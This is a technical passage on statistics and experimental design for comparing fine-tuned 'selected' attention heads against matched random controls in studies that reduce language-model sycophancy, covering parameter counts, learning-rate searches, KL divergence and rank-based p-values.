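Overlap is a bigger issue in layer-matched draws. With 40 heads per layer and *k*ₗ selected heads in layer *l*, the expected number of shared heads is the sum of *k*ₗ²/40 over the layers. This is 6.4 if the selected set has four heads in each of 16 layers, and 12.8 if it has eight heads in each of eight layers. In the second case, a fifth of the random set would be selected heads on average. Excluding the selected heads from the draw gives a cleaner contrast, and *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) excludes them from all its random draws.

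Excluding the selected heads biases the control when they make up a large part of a layer. If the selected set includes 16 of the 40 heads, only 24 remain, and the factor in the formula rises to 1.67 for that layer. If it includes 20, the other 20 are the only possible control, so every draw is the same. If it includes more than 20, too few heads remain for a matched draw. The remaining heads are also the ones the method ranked lowest in that layer, so the control is no longer random with respect to the ranking.

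Excluding the selected heads from the random draws can make a worthless ranking look good. Suppose the ranking is unrelated to how well heads train. If the selected heads stay in the pool, the selected set is effectively one more random draw, and it has a 1 in 21 chance of beating 20 others. But if the selected set takes exactly half the heads in every layer it uses and the researcher excludes those heads, each layer-matched random set must contain all the remaining heads in those layers, so all 20 sets are identical. Apart from training noise, the selected set then has a 1 in 2 chance of beating all of them.

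A sensible rule is to exclude the selected heads when they make up a small part of each layer, and otherwise to leave them in and report the overlap. Excluding heads that narrowly missed selection is harder to justify, because a fair random set should be able to include them, such as the head ranked 65th in SPT. For one control on Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang removed the 96 highest-scoring heads from the pool, although only 32 had been selected. This sharpens the contrast but shifts the control towards lower-ranked heads.

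### Matching heads on what they do

Layer-matched random heads can still differ from the selected heads in how strongly they attend to the user's challenge. Chen and colleagues found that their top 64 heads had an average attention score of 0.46 on the challenge, compared with 0.15 for the other heads, so a typical random set attends to it much less. To test whether this difference explains the selected set's advantage, one could draw heads that attend strongly to the challenge but had little effect on the apology in path patching.

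One way to draw random heads is to sort them into bands first. Kadir and Sonntag measured how much attention each head gave to image tokens and divided the heads into five equal bands. They then replaced each selected head with a random one from the same layer and band. When a band had no heads left in that layer, they drew from the nearest band in the same layer. This keeps the random heads roughly equal to the selected ones in depth and attention, while leaving many possible draws.

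Zhang instead matched each selected head in turn to the unused head that sent the most similar amount of attention from the second image to the first. This gave three sets with no heads in common. The matches got worse as the best candidates ran out. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first set had 98.5% as much of this attention as the selected heads, and the third had 80.3%. Layer-matched random heads had 35% to 43%.

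A match can also depend on the prompts used to measure it. Zhang measured attention on synthetic shapes but trained the heads on photographs. On the photographs, the matched sets had 1.3 to 1.7 times as much attention between images as the selected set. A study of sycophancy should measure the matched feature on the dialogues used for training.

Training the selected heads raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training layer-matched heads instead gave an average of 67.7%, and training attention-matched heads gave 67.9%. Neither depth nor the amount of attention alone explains the remaining gap of 3.3 to 3.5 points. But the attention-matched heads could come from any layer, so the two factors together might explain more of it.

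Matching controls on more properties does not always make them harder to beat. Kadir and Sonntag's steering test forces heads to attend to a chosen part of an image. None of 12 selected head sets beat all 20 of its layer-matched control sets, but four beat all 20 of the control sets matched on both layer and attention. Scores varied widely within both groups. Reporting both controls is safer than assuming that the more closely matched one is stricter.

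In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) matched heads on six features at once. They studied Pythia, a family of small open models, early in training, when the models tend to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "John" instead of "Mary". They selected a set of heads that pushed the model towards the repeated name and replaced each head's output at the last token with its average output on prompts without a repeated name. They then measured how far the model's preference moved towards the correct name.

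Three of the six features were the head's attention to each of the three places where a name appeared. The others were the size of its output, how strongly that output favoured the repeated name, and how specifically the head carried the identity of the name at its first mention. Dahiya and Blondin standardized each feature within a layer, so that all six were on the same scale. They then measured the distance between a selected head *s* and a candidate *c* in the same layer as

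*d*(*s*, *c*) = √[(*z*ₛ₁ − *z*꜀₁)² + … + (*z*ₛ₆ − *z*꜀₆)²],

where each *z* is a standardized feature. Using the closest candidates and excluding the selected heads, they built 200 control ensembles, each the same size as the selected set.

In the released Pythia model with 160 million weights, replacing the 21 selected heads improved the difference between the two names' logits by 1.092, while the best of the 200 controls improved it by 0.056. In a separately trained model of the same size, the improvement was 0.319 for the selected set and 0.316 for the best control. A stricter measure also required the correct name to do better against an unrelated third name. On this measure, the second model's selected set scored 0.240, at the 99th percentile of the controls, and the best control scored 0.250.

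Each layer in this experiment had only 12 heads, and the released model's selected set included four of them in two of the layers, so the 200 ensembles must have shared many heads.

The experiment replaced activations without changing any weights, so it provides no evidence about which heads are best to fine-tune. Its matching procedure would work for SPT, but each control set would need its own training run, and 200 runs would take a lot of compute.

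If heads matched to the selected heads on attention to the user's challenge reduced sycophancy just as much, localization would still have worked, because a simple attention measurement could identify the useful heads. Path patching would be unnecessary. The comparison heads should not be matched on the selection score itself, because that would remove the difference being tested.

### Whole layers, neurons and scattered weights

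The simplest alternative to picking heads is to unfreeze the attention in a whole layer. Each layer of Llama-2-13B has 40 heads, so 64 heads amount to 1.6 layers, and a fair comparison would use the top 40 heads against one layer or the top 80 against two adjacent layers. Kadir and Sonntag faced the same mismatch, and in one check compared their 100 selected heads with three adjacent layers containing 96. Llama-2-13B has only 40 single layers and 39 adjacent pairs, so a well-funded study could train every one instead of sampling.

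If training the selected heads works better than training whole layers, that is fairly weak evidence for the selection method, because the selected heads are usually spread over many layers and the spread alone could be an advantage. Adewuyi and colleagues got poor results from training only the first or last layer, which suggests that the spread might help.

For methods that select neurons, the control should use randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer as the selected set. At the 3% budget that O'Brien and colleagues used, the random set would be expected to share only about 3% of its neurons with the selected set, so excluding the selected neurons from the draw would rarely cause trouble. It also helps to match the two sets on how strongly their neurons respond to the training dialogues. Neurons that are nearly always inactive receive little gradient, so a control with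 many of them would perform worse for that reason alone.

The kind of component can matter as well as its location. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, edited facts in language models by training the MLP layers they had identified as where fact lookup happens. Their baselines included random components of any kind, random MLP components, all the MLPs and the whole model. The random MLPs tested whether it would have been enough to train only MLPs, without knowing what each one does. SPT's baseline should likewise consist of random heads, because if it mixed heads and MLPs, a difference in results could come from either the choice of heads or the choice to train attention.

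A control that trains randomly scattered weights matches the localized method only in the number of trainable weights. For SPT, this control would be a random 4% mask over the attention matrices. If training whole selected heads did better, it would suggest that concentrating training in those heads helps. A tie would be hard to interpret, because the mask also covers some of the weights in the selected heads. For a method that picks individual weights, shuffling its mask within each matrix is a better control, because it keeps the number of trainable weights in each matrix the same.

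### Lowest-ranked components

Some studies compare the top of a ranking with the bottom. Genadi and colleagues compared the attention patterns of the 32 heads in Gemma-3 whose outputs best revealed sycophancy with those of the 32 whose outputs revealed it least. The top heads focused on the later part of the dialogue, while the bottom heads attended more evenly. This comparison is a reasonable way to describe what a ranking has found, but the bottom group is a weaker training baseline than a random set because its components may be unusually hard to train.

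Shi and colleagues show why in a simple model of training, in which the steps are infinitely small. If only the heads in a set *S* can change, the loss falls at the rate

−dℒ/d*t* = Σ ‖*g*ₕ‖²,

where *g*ₕ is the gradient for head *h* and the sum runs over the heads in *S*. Suppose the top heads have gradients of size 2, typical heads 1 and the bottom heads 0.2. For sets of equal size, the initial rates are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 0.04. The top set learns four times as fast as a typical set but 100 times as fast as the bottom one. Most of the gap between top and bottom comes from how bad the bottom heads are.

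In practice the effect is smaller, because the Adam optimizer rescales gradients and a higher learning rate can help weak heads. When Shi and colleagues tried higher rates for the bottom half of their ranking, though, the gap to the top half generally remained. A ranking whose top half beats its bottom half may still not beat random selection. In their comparisons, the top half always beat the bottom half, but a random half sometimes beat the top half.

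Their ranking uses gradient size directly, whereas SPT's uses path patching. The problem probably affects SPT too, because a head's weights receive gradient only through the effect of its output on the loss, so a head whose output hardly affects the reply will tend to learn slowly.

SPT's scores also have a sign, which makes "lowest-ranked" ambiguous. A strongly negative score means replacing the head's output makes an apology less likely, so the head was promoting the apology. A score near zero means the head has little effect. A strongly positive score means the head was suppressing the apology, and such heads might be very good to train. Researchers who use the bottom of the ranking should specify whether they mean the heads with little effect or the heads with the opposite effect.

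Bottom-ranked sets are still useful as a first check. If they train as well as the top-ranked set, the ranking doesn't predict which sets train well, and there is little reason to run many random draws. *Concrete Ticket Search* combines this check with a more informative one, shuffling within layers.

### Components from a rival method

A rival method can supply a set of the same size for comparison. For SPT, the obvious candidates are heads ranked by gradient size, as in Shi and colleagues' work, or by how well a probe can detect sycophancy from them, as in Genadi and colleagues'. The study should report how many heads the SPT set and the rival set share. If they shared 50 of 64, only the other 14 in each set could account for any difference in results.

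Rival sets work best as baselines when they contain the same kind of component. O'Brien and colleagues compared their neuron method with SPT, for which they trained the 48 top-ranked heads. A difference in results could come from the selection methods or from training neurons rather than heads. Beating a rival also shows only which of the two methods is better, and both might do no better than random sets.

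As a baseline, Su and colleagues ran the pruning methods on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the resulting networks on the real data. These networks did as well as those pruned using real images, so the methods had used almost no information from the data. For SPT, one could run path patching on prompt pairs that differ in something unrelated to agreement, then train the 64 top-ranked heads. If this reduced sycophancy as much as training the original heads, the original ranking would probably be finding heads that strongly influence replies in general.

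### What a win over each control supports

The conclusions in the table assume several draws wherever the control is random, as well as equal training budgets.

| Control | What it matches | What a win by the selected set supports |
|---|---|---|
| Heads from the whole model | Number of heads | The selection beats chance, possibly only because of its layers |
| Layer-matched heads | Number of heads in each layer | The choice of heads within layers matters |
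| Feature-matched heads | Number of heads and the measured features, with layer if included | The advantage goes beyond those features |
| Whole layers or adjacent blocks | Approximate number of heads | The selection beats unfreezing an arbitrary block |
| Random neurons, for neuron methods | Number of neurons, ideally in each layer | The choice of neurons matters |
| Scattered weights | Number of weights | Training these whole heads beats spreading the same budget thinly |
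| Lowest-ranked components | Number and kind of components | The ranking has some bearing on training, but may not beat chance |
| A rival method's components | Number and, ideally, kind of components | This method beats the rival, but may not beat chance |
| The same method run on irrelevant data | Method and number of components | The sycophancy prompts contributed useful information |

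## How to match parameter count, training effort and behavioural change

Runs that train selected heads and runs that train random heads can differ in how many weights they train, how much training and tuning they get, and how much they change the model's behaviour. No design can hold all three equal, because a set of heads that learns faster will change the model more in the same number of steps. The practical solution is to keep the number of trained weights and the amount of training and tuning equal, then compare the runs at several levels of behavioural change.

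### Counting trainable weights

In Llama-2-13B, the residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token, and each head works with 128. A head's query, key and value matrices each turn 5,120 numbers into 128, and its output matrix turns 128 back into 5,120. All four therefore have 5,120 × 128 weights. For a model of width *d* and heads of width *d*ₕ,

weights per head = 4 × *d* × *d*ₕ = 4 × 5,120 × 128 = 2,621,440.

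Multiplying by 64 gives 167.8 million, which agrees with the 168 million that Chen and colleagues report. Their other counts for the Llama-2 and Mistral models follow from the same formula, provided it includes only the matrices they trained:

| Model | Width | Heads trained | Matrices per head | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 4 | 67.1 million |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | 64 | 4 | 167.8 million |
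| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 2 | 33.6 million |
| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 192 | 2 | 402.7 million |

Mistral-7B has the same width as Llama-2-7B but half the parameter count per head, because the count leaves out the key and value matrices that Mistral's heads share (grouped-query attention). Each layer has 32 heads, and each group of four shares one set of these matrices.

If a study trains the shared matrices too, two sets with the same number of heads can have different numbers of trainable weights. In Mistral, 32 heads from 32 different groups would have 67.1 million trainable weights, while 32 heads that filled eight whole groups would have 41.9 million. Random heads tend to be scattered over many groups, so a random set could easily have more trainable weights than the selected set if the selected heads are clustered.

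The formula also helps catch reporting mistakes. For Qwen-72B, Chen and colleagues list 14.2 billion weights for full fine-tuning and 168 million for SPT, but these are the figures for Qwen-14B, evidently copied into the wrong row. By the formula, training all four matrices in 192 heads of Qwen-72B would involve about 805 million weights.

Counting matters most when two runs train different kinds of component. An MLP block in Llama-2-13B has three matrices that connect the 5,120 numbers of the residual stream to 13,824 neurons:

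3 × 5,120 × 13,824 = 212.3 million weights.

In one test, Chen and colleagues trained their 64 heads together with the MLP block that had the largest direct effect on the apology. Adding the block lowered truthfulness from 86.7% to 84.8%, and accuracy before the challenge from 47.0% to 43.6%. They concluded that tuning an MLP harms the model more than tuning heads does. But the block also raised the number of trainable weights from 168 million to 380 million, so the larger budget could have caused the harm. Training the top 145 heads would have tested this, because the block has exactly as many weights as 81 heads.

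Each neuron in this model has 3 × 5,120 = 15,360 weights, so one head has as many weights as about 171 neurons. SPT's whole budget is equivalent to about 10,900 neurons, or 2% of those in the model.

### Matching LoRA adapters

In LoRA, the adapted version of a weight matrix *W* is

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *r* is the rank and *α* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *B* is *m* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *n*, so the adapter has *r*(*m* + *n*) trainable parameters. When the adapted layers all have the same shape, the total is proportional to the rank times the number of adapted layers.

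This rule fails for single heads. In Llama-2-13B, a rank-16 adapter on a layer's whole query matrix has 16 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 163,840 parameters, and one on a single head's part of that matrix has 16 × (5,120 + 128) = 83,968. Separate adapters on all four matrices of 64 heads, 4% of the model's 1,600, would have 21.5 million parameters, which is 82% of the 26.2 million in ordinary adapters covering every head.

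Chen and colleagues found that LoRA on the selected heads gave 86.2% truthfulness, compared with 79.7% for ordinary LoRA. They give no parameter counts for the two runs, so it is unclear how closely the budgets matched. The same kind of adapter on 64 random heads would have been a better comparison. If the selected heads in a layer share one adapter, the random set should also be layer-matched, because otherwise the two sets may need different numbers of adapters.

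In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested how much parameter count matters. They trained LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B in all 32 layers or in a window of eight early, middle or late layers. The training material included new words, invented facts and rules of behaviour, such as asking for a recipient when the user requests an email without naming one. They measured transfer (accuracy when the model has to use what it learned in a new way) and boundedness (how often it correctly withholds the learned response).

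When every adapter had rank 8, adapting all 32 layers took four times as many parameters as adapting one 8-layer window. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore ran two controls with equal parameter counts, using three random seeds for each condition. In one, they raised the rank in the windows to 32, so that 8 layers at rank 32 matched 32 layers at rank 8. In the other, they lowered the rank in the full set to 2, so that 32 layers at rank 2 matched 8 layers at rank 8.

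For invented facts, the extra parameters made little difference. With rank-8 adapters, transfer was 82.0% when all layers were trained and 63.1% when only the late window was. Raising the late window to rank 32 gave 62.4%, and cutting the all-layer adapters to rank 2 gave 86.0%. The advantage of training all layers therefore came from the spread of the adapters rather than their size, which is another reason to use layer-matched random heads.

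The behavioural rules are closer to what SPT has to teach, because the model should hold firm when it is right and give way when it is wrong. At rank 8, the late window scored slightly higher than the middle one on direct and reworded prompts (93.1% against 88.0% accuracy), but its boundedness was only 64.2%, compared with 85.8%. The gap in boundedness persisted in both controls. The two windows always had the same number of parameters, so two models can match in parameter count, score similarly on the trained behaviour and still differ greatly in when they apply it.

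One result did reverse after matching. For new words, transfer had been 84.9% with all layers and 40.6% with the early window. In the control, it was 52.9% with all layers at rank 2 and 64.2% with the early window. But the early window had rank 8 both times, so the change in budget can't explain its rise from 40.6% to 64.2%. Its standard deviation over the three seeds in the control was 22 points, so noise may explain much of the reversal.

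Adapters with nearly equal parameter counts can perform differently depending on which component they modify. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instruction data with adapters on either the attention matrices (rank 256, 0.25 billion parameters) or the MLP matrices (rank 128, 0.24 billion). The attention adapters did clearly worse, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. The same ordering held on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning on maths problems.

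None of these tasks involved sycophancy, so the result does not show that SPT should train neurons instead of heads.

### Data, steps and stopping

Each run should use the same dialogues in the same order, with the same batch size. If one run had a higher proportion of dialogues in which the assistant keeps its answer, that would raise truthfulness regardless of which heads were trained.

Matching training steps is better than matching hours. Chen and colleagues processed 9.7 examples per second with SPT and 2.8 with full fine-tuning. Speed can also differ between two sets of 64 heads, because training has to calculate gradients back to the earliest layer that contains a trainable head. A set confined to late layers will finish sooner, but it should still get the same number of steps.

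A fixed number of steps can favour the selected heads if the researcher chose that number by watching only their loss. Random heads may learn more slowly and still be improving when the selected heads have stopped. The simplest check is to continue both runs until their losses flatten. If the study uses early stopping, every run needs the same validation data, the same interval between checks and the same maximum number of steps. Chen and colleagues stopped training when the loss converged, which gave SPT twice as many steps as full fine-tuning. Unequal step counts are acceptable when comparing best results but not when comparing learning speed.

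The amount of training data can introduce the same bias. For each task, Ramnauth and Scassellati trained adapters in all layers and chose the smallest number of examples that brought performance close to its peak. They then trained the windows on the same number, which may have been too few for some of them. Repeating the comparison with more data would show whether a weak window only needed more examples.

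### A learning-rate search for every set

Comparing methods without tuning the learning rate for each is the easiest way to create a false margin between them. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tested nine of the improved versions against ordinary LoRA and searched over learning rates for each method, the best scores were generally within one or two points of each other.

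Their results for one version, PiSSA, show how much depends on the rate. PiSSA starts its adapters from the largest components of the original weight matrices. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, on maths problems and got these accuracies:

| Learning rate | PiSSA | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.0011 | 15.5% | 19.8% |
| Best for each method | 20.7% | 20.5% |

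A paper that used only the lower learning rate would report a gain of more than four points for PiSSA, and one that used only the higher rate would report a loss of about the same size. The real difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found that the learning rate had a strong effect, with ordinary LoRA's average on a set of language tests rising from 55.2 at the lowest rate tried to 79.7 at 0.0001.

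Sparse random masks are an extreme case, because each trainable weight has to move further. When Xu and Zhang fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the best learning rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05, or 50,000 times higher, for a mask that left 0.001% of the weights trainable.

Sixty-four random heads have as many weights as 64 selected ones, so their best learning rates should be much closer, though they may still differ. Path patching picks heads with a strong direct effect on the reply, so a small change to such a head may be enough to change the behaviour. Random heads have weaker effects on average, so they probably have to change more. A learning rate tuned on the selected heads would then be too low for them.

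The following truthfulness scores are invented to show the effect:

| Peak learning rate | Selected heads | Random heads, average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 81 | 62 | 19 |
| 0.00001 | 86 | 72 | 14 |
| 0.00002 | 84 | 79 | 5 |
| 0.00004 | 76 | 82 | −6 |
| 0.00008 | 55 | 74 | −19 |

A researcher who tuned the learning rate only for the selected heads would choose 0.00001 and report a margin of 14 points. When each kind of set uses its own best rate, the margin is 86 − 82 = 4 points, so the other 10 points come from the unequal search.

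An equal search uses the same number of trials, the same spacing between learning rates and the same validation data, but the ranges can differ. If the best rate for either kind of set is at the edge of its range, the search should continue past it. Lee and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate mattered far more than tuning the batch size, so a study with little compute should tune the learning rate first. Longer training can partly make up for a low rate, as Xu and Zhang found with sparse masks, but then the runs no longer have the same number of steps.

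Searching separately for every random set takes 100 runs with 20 sets and five rates. It takes only 35 runs to try the five rates on three extra random sets and use the rate with the best average for the 20 main sets. This slightly favours the selected set, whose rate is tailored to it, so a fuller search should follow if that set wins by only a small margin.

Choosing the best of several noisy runs also inflates the score. If five rates are equally good and repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, the best of the five will look about 2.3 points better than it is. Retraining at the chosen rate with new seeds and reporting only those runs avoids this.

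The number of heads also needs care. Chen and colleagues chose 64 after a sweep using the top-ranked heads, which could favour those heads if random ones do best at a different number. They also give two peak learning rates for SPT on Llama-2-13B, 0.000005 in the main description and 0.00001 in the list of settings. Anyone adding a random baseline to the experiment would have to run the search again.

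### Measuring behavioural change

Models given the same amount of training can still differ in how much their sycophancy falls. A test of whether localized fine-tuning causes fewer side effects therefore has to compare models at the same reduction in sycophancy, rather than at the end of training.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used this approach to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each model's score on the new task against its average on older ones. For each method they drew the Pareto frontier, the line through the models that no other model beat on one score without scoring lower on the other. At equal performance on the new task, supervised fine-tuning lost more of the older skills. The same plot would work for selected and random heads, with truthfulness on one axis and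 arithmetic on the other. Both kinds of heads need the same number of models, because trying more settings tends to push the frontier outwards.

Another option is to match runs on KL divergence. If the tuned model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the original gives it *q*ᵢ, then

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

averaged over many positions in a text. Swapping *p* and *q* changes the result, so a study should state which order it used.

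The choice of text matters even more. Chen and colleagues measured KL divergence on 1,000 ordinary web texts, where most of the change is unintended. In dialogues where the user challenges an answer, much of the change is the whole purpose of the training. SPT raised Llama-2-13B's confidence from 0.08% to 71.9%. If we treat those frequencies as probabilities, the change in how often the model admits a mistake is enough to produce a divergence of

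0.719 ln(0.719/0.0008) + 0.281 ln(0.281/0.9992) ≈ 4.5

per reply. Any other set of heads that reached the same confidence would have at least this much. Matching KL divergence on the challenge dialogues is therefore partly a way of matching the effect, while matching it on ordinary text controls for unintended change.

The evidence that KL divergence predicts damage is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence measured on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task.

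*TMS* (2026) shows mathematically that, for any test scored between 0 and 1, the average score can change by no more than the average of √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence over the whole reply to each test prompt. A tiny divergence therefore guarantees little damage, but the limit is loose. SPT's divergence on web text was 0.0026 per token, which would add up to 0.26 over a 100-token reply. The limit would then be √0.52 = 0.72, or 72 points on a percentage scale. Two models with the same KL divergence could easily differ in arithmetic, so a study still has to test arithmetic directly.

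It helps to measure divergence on several kinds of text. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares two training methods that reached similar accuracy on the trained tasks, but on one general benchmark, one lost 3.7 points and the other gained 0.8. The paper also divides the divergence on other tasks by the divergence on the task in training. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be divergence on ordinary text divided by divergence on challenge dialogues. A lower ratio for the selected heads would suggest that training them changes the model more selectively.

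### A comparison that reverses

Comparing runs at equal effect requires several measurements from each run. Suppose a researcher saves the model every 60 steps and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration. "Arithmetic loss" is the drop in arithmetic score since the start, in points, and the KL divergence is measured on ordinary text.

| Steps | Selected: truthfulness | Selected: arithmetic loss | Selected: KL | Random: truthfulness | Random: arithmetic loss | Random: KL |
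|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 54 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.0006 |
| 120 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.0011 | 58 | 0.9 | 0.0011 |
| 180 | 82 | 1.8 | 0.0020 | 68 | 1.5 | 0.0016 |
| 240 | 86 | 3.0 | 0.0031 | 74 | 2.0 | 0.0020 |

At equal truthfulness, tuning the selected heads does less damage to arithmetic than tuning the random heads. The selected heads reached 74% truthfulness at step 120, with an arithmetic loss of 0.6 points, whereas the random heads took 240 steps to reach it and lost 2.0 points. At step 240, the selected heads have the larger arithmetic loss, 3.0 points against 2.0, but they have also reduced sycophancy much more, so comparing the two at the same step is not a fair test of the sparing claim.

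The KL column also allows a comparison at the same amount of change on ordinary text. At a divergence of 0.0020, truthfulness is 82% with the selected heads and 74% with the random ones. These numbers are invented, and a different set could just as easily favour the random heads.

When no saved model falls on the target, the researcher can interpolate between the two nearest ones. The comparison should stay within the range that both curves cover. Here, the researcher can conclude nothing about side effects at 86%, because the random heads never reached that level. It is best to choose the target before seeing the side effects, or to report the whole curve.

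With several random sets, the researcher plots a separate curve for each, finds each set's arithmetic loss at the target, and averages the losses. Some sets may never reach the target. If the study left them out without comment, it would be comparing the selected heads with only the more successful random sets, so it should report how many failed and repeat the comparison at a lower target.

The learning-rate schedule can distort these curves. In SPT the rate falls gradually to zero, so training is still taking large steps at the halfway point, and a model saved then may be worse than one from a complete run of half the length. A constant rate, as in the experiments by Thinking Machines, makes saved models easier to compare. Separate runs of different lengths also work, but use more compute.

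The two models should also have similar correction rates at the chosen target. If they do not, they have learned different things, and comparing their arithmetic scores will not show which set of heads was better to train.

### A checklist

- Train the same kind and number of components, and the same matrices in each. If that is impossible, report the number of trainable weights in every run and include results at more than one size.
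- In models with shared keys and values, train only the query and output matrices, or match the number of key-value groups. Otherwise, report how many groups each set changes.
- With LoRA, match the actual parameter count as well as the rank. If the counts differ, report the rank, the adapted layers and whether heads share an adapter.
- Use the same dialogues, order, batch size and number of steps. If stopping times differ, report the rule, the steps each run took and the loss curves.
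- Give each kind of set an equal learning-rate search on validation data, then retrain with new seeds. If the random sets share a rate, report how it was chosen and the results for the neighbouring rates.
- Compare side effects at equal truthfulness and a similar correction rate, using the same challenge script and reply limit. If the curves do not overlap, report them in full and draw no conclusion about sparing.
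- When matching on KL divergence, use the same text and the same order of the two models. Report the arithmetic and coding scores as well, because equal divergence does not guarantee equal damage.

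## How large a margin over random sets is enough

Even with matched budgets, the selected heads will almost never score exactly the same as random ones. Judging their lead requires checking whether the selected set beats the average random set and whether it beats nearly all the random sets.

Suppose random sets average 74% truthfulness with a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points, and the selected set scores 79%. With enough draws, the researcher can be confident that 79% is above the random-set average. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one random set in six does at least as well.

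A developer who only wants to know whether these heads were better than a blind pick can compare them with the average random set. Crediting the path patching ranking requires a larger margin, because if the ranking were unrelated to how well heads train, its top 64 would be just another random set, and about half of random sets beat the average.

### Beating the average random set

Let *m* be the average score of *R* random sets, each trained once, and *s* the SD of their scores. Let *x* be the selected set's average over *n* runs that differ only in their training seed, and *v* the SD of those runs. The standard error of the margin is

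SE(*x* − *m*) = √(*s*²/*R* + *v*²/*n*).

With 19 random sets, five selected runs, *s* = 5 and *v* = 2, the standard error is √(1.32 + 0.80) = 1.45 points. The margin is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 2.1 standard errors, or 3.1 points.

A set can easily pass this test by luck. In this example, roughly one worthless ranking in four would score significantly above the average. Drawing more random sets makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the standard error without reducing the chance variation in the chosen set's score.

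One remedy is to repeat the selection in several models. A ranking no better than chance has an even chance of beating the median random set in each model, so it has a 1 in 32 chance of beating it in all five of five models. Five random sets per model would be enough for this test, provided that the models are not closely related.

### Beating nearly all random sets

Within a single model, the researcher can ask how high one more random set might score. Its score differs from *m* because the new set has its own luck, with variance σ², and because *m* is only an estimate, with variance σ²/*R*. The difference therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/*R*). Since σ also has to come from the same draws, the multiplier comes from the *t* distribution with *R* − 1 degrees of freedom. There is a short proof in the University of Maryland's *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal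 distribution* (2005). The resulting prediction limit is

limit = *m* + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*R*).

With *t* at its 95th percentile, a new random set has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. These are the values for an SD of 5 points, along with the lowest *p*-value that a simple ranking of the sets could give:

| Random sets | Standard error of their mean | Limit above the mean, in SDs | Limit above the mean, in points | Lowest rank *p*-value |
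|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 11.7 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.091 |
| 19 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 0.050 |
| 39 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 0.025 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 0.010 |

Going from 19 draws to 99 more than halves the standard error but lowers the limit by only about half a point, because extra draws don't make random sets more alike. The limit is high with five draws mainly because five scores give a poor estimate of the SD. If the five scores have an SD of 5, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14.

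Medical researchers use the same formula to compare one patient with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of one person with synaesthesia, explains that with fewer than 50 controls, ordinary *z*-scores make the case look more unusual than it is. A score 1.645 SDs above the mean of five random sets would appear to be in the top 5%, but a new random set would reach that level about 10% of the time.

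Five training seeds also shouldn't be counted as five sets, because all five runs train the same 64 heads. Averaging the runs reduces training noise but not the variation that comes from which heads were picked. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a software manual page from the US standards institute, replaces √(1 + 1/*R*) with √(1/*R* + 1/*k*) when the limit is for the average of *k* new draws. Setting *k* to 5 for a selected set trained with five seeds would wrongly cut the limit from 1.8 SDs to 0.9 with 19 draws.

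The formula assumes roughly normal scores, and NIST warns that this assumption matters most when either sample is small. Here, one sample is a single new draw. The scores may not be normal, because truthfulness can't exceed 100% and training runs occasionally collapse. One collapsed random run would lower the mean and raise the SD.

### The rank *p*-value

Ranking the sets avoids the assumption of normality. Let *b* be the number of random sets that score at least as high as the selected one. Then

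*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*R* + 1).

If the ranking is worthless, the selected set is equally likely to finish in any of the *R* + 1 positions among itself and *R* random sets. Its chance of finishing first is therefore 1/(*R* + 1), which is also the lowest possible *p*-value. With five random sets the minimum is 0.167, so Chen and colleagues' comparison could not have reached 0.05 by rank, however large the margin. Nineteen random sets are just enough if the selected set beats them all, and 39 are needed to allow for one random set that does better.

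The simpler fraction *b*/*R* is wrong, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. They found the error throughout genomics, where software often reported *p*-values of exactly zero. With 20 random sets, a selected set passes *b*/*R* ≤ 0.05 if it ranks first or second among the 21 sets. A worthless ranking does that 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the correct formula is exact when the draws all differ from one another and from the original. Repeats are practically impossible when drawing 64 heads out of 1,600, but they can happen when a layer-matched draw has few heads to choose from.

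Strictly, the researcher should score the selected set the same way as the random sets, with one run each. Using the selected set's average over five seeds is acceptable and usually makes the test slightly stricter, because an average is less likely than a single run to be extreme by luck. Using the best of five seeds would make the test invalid.

### How far apart random draws can be

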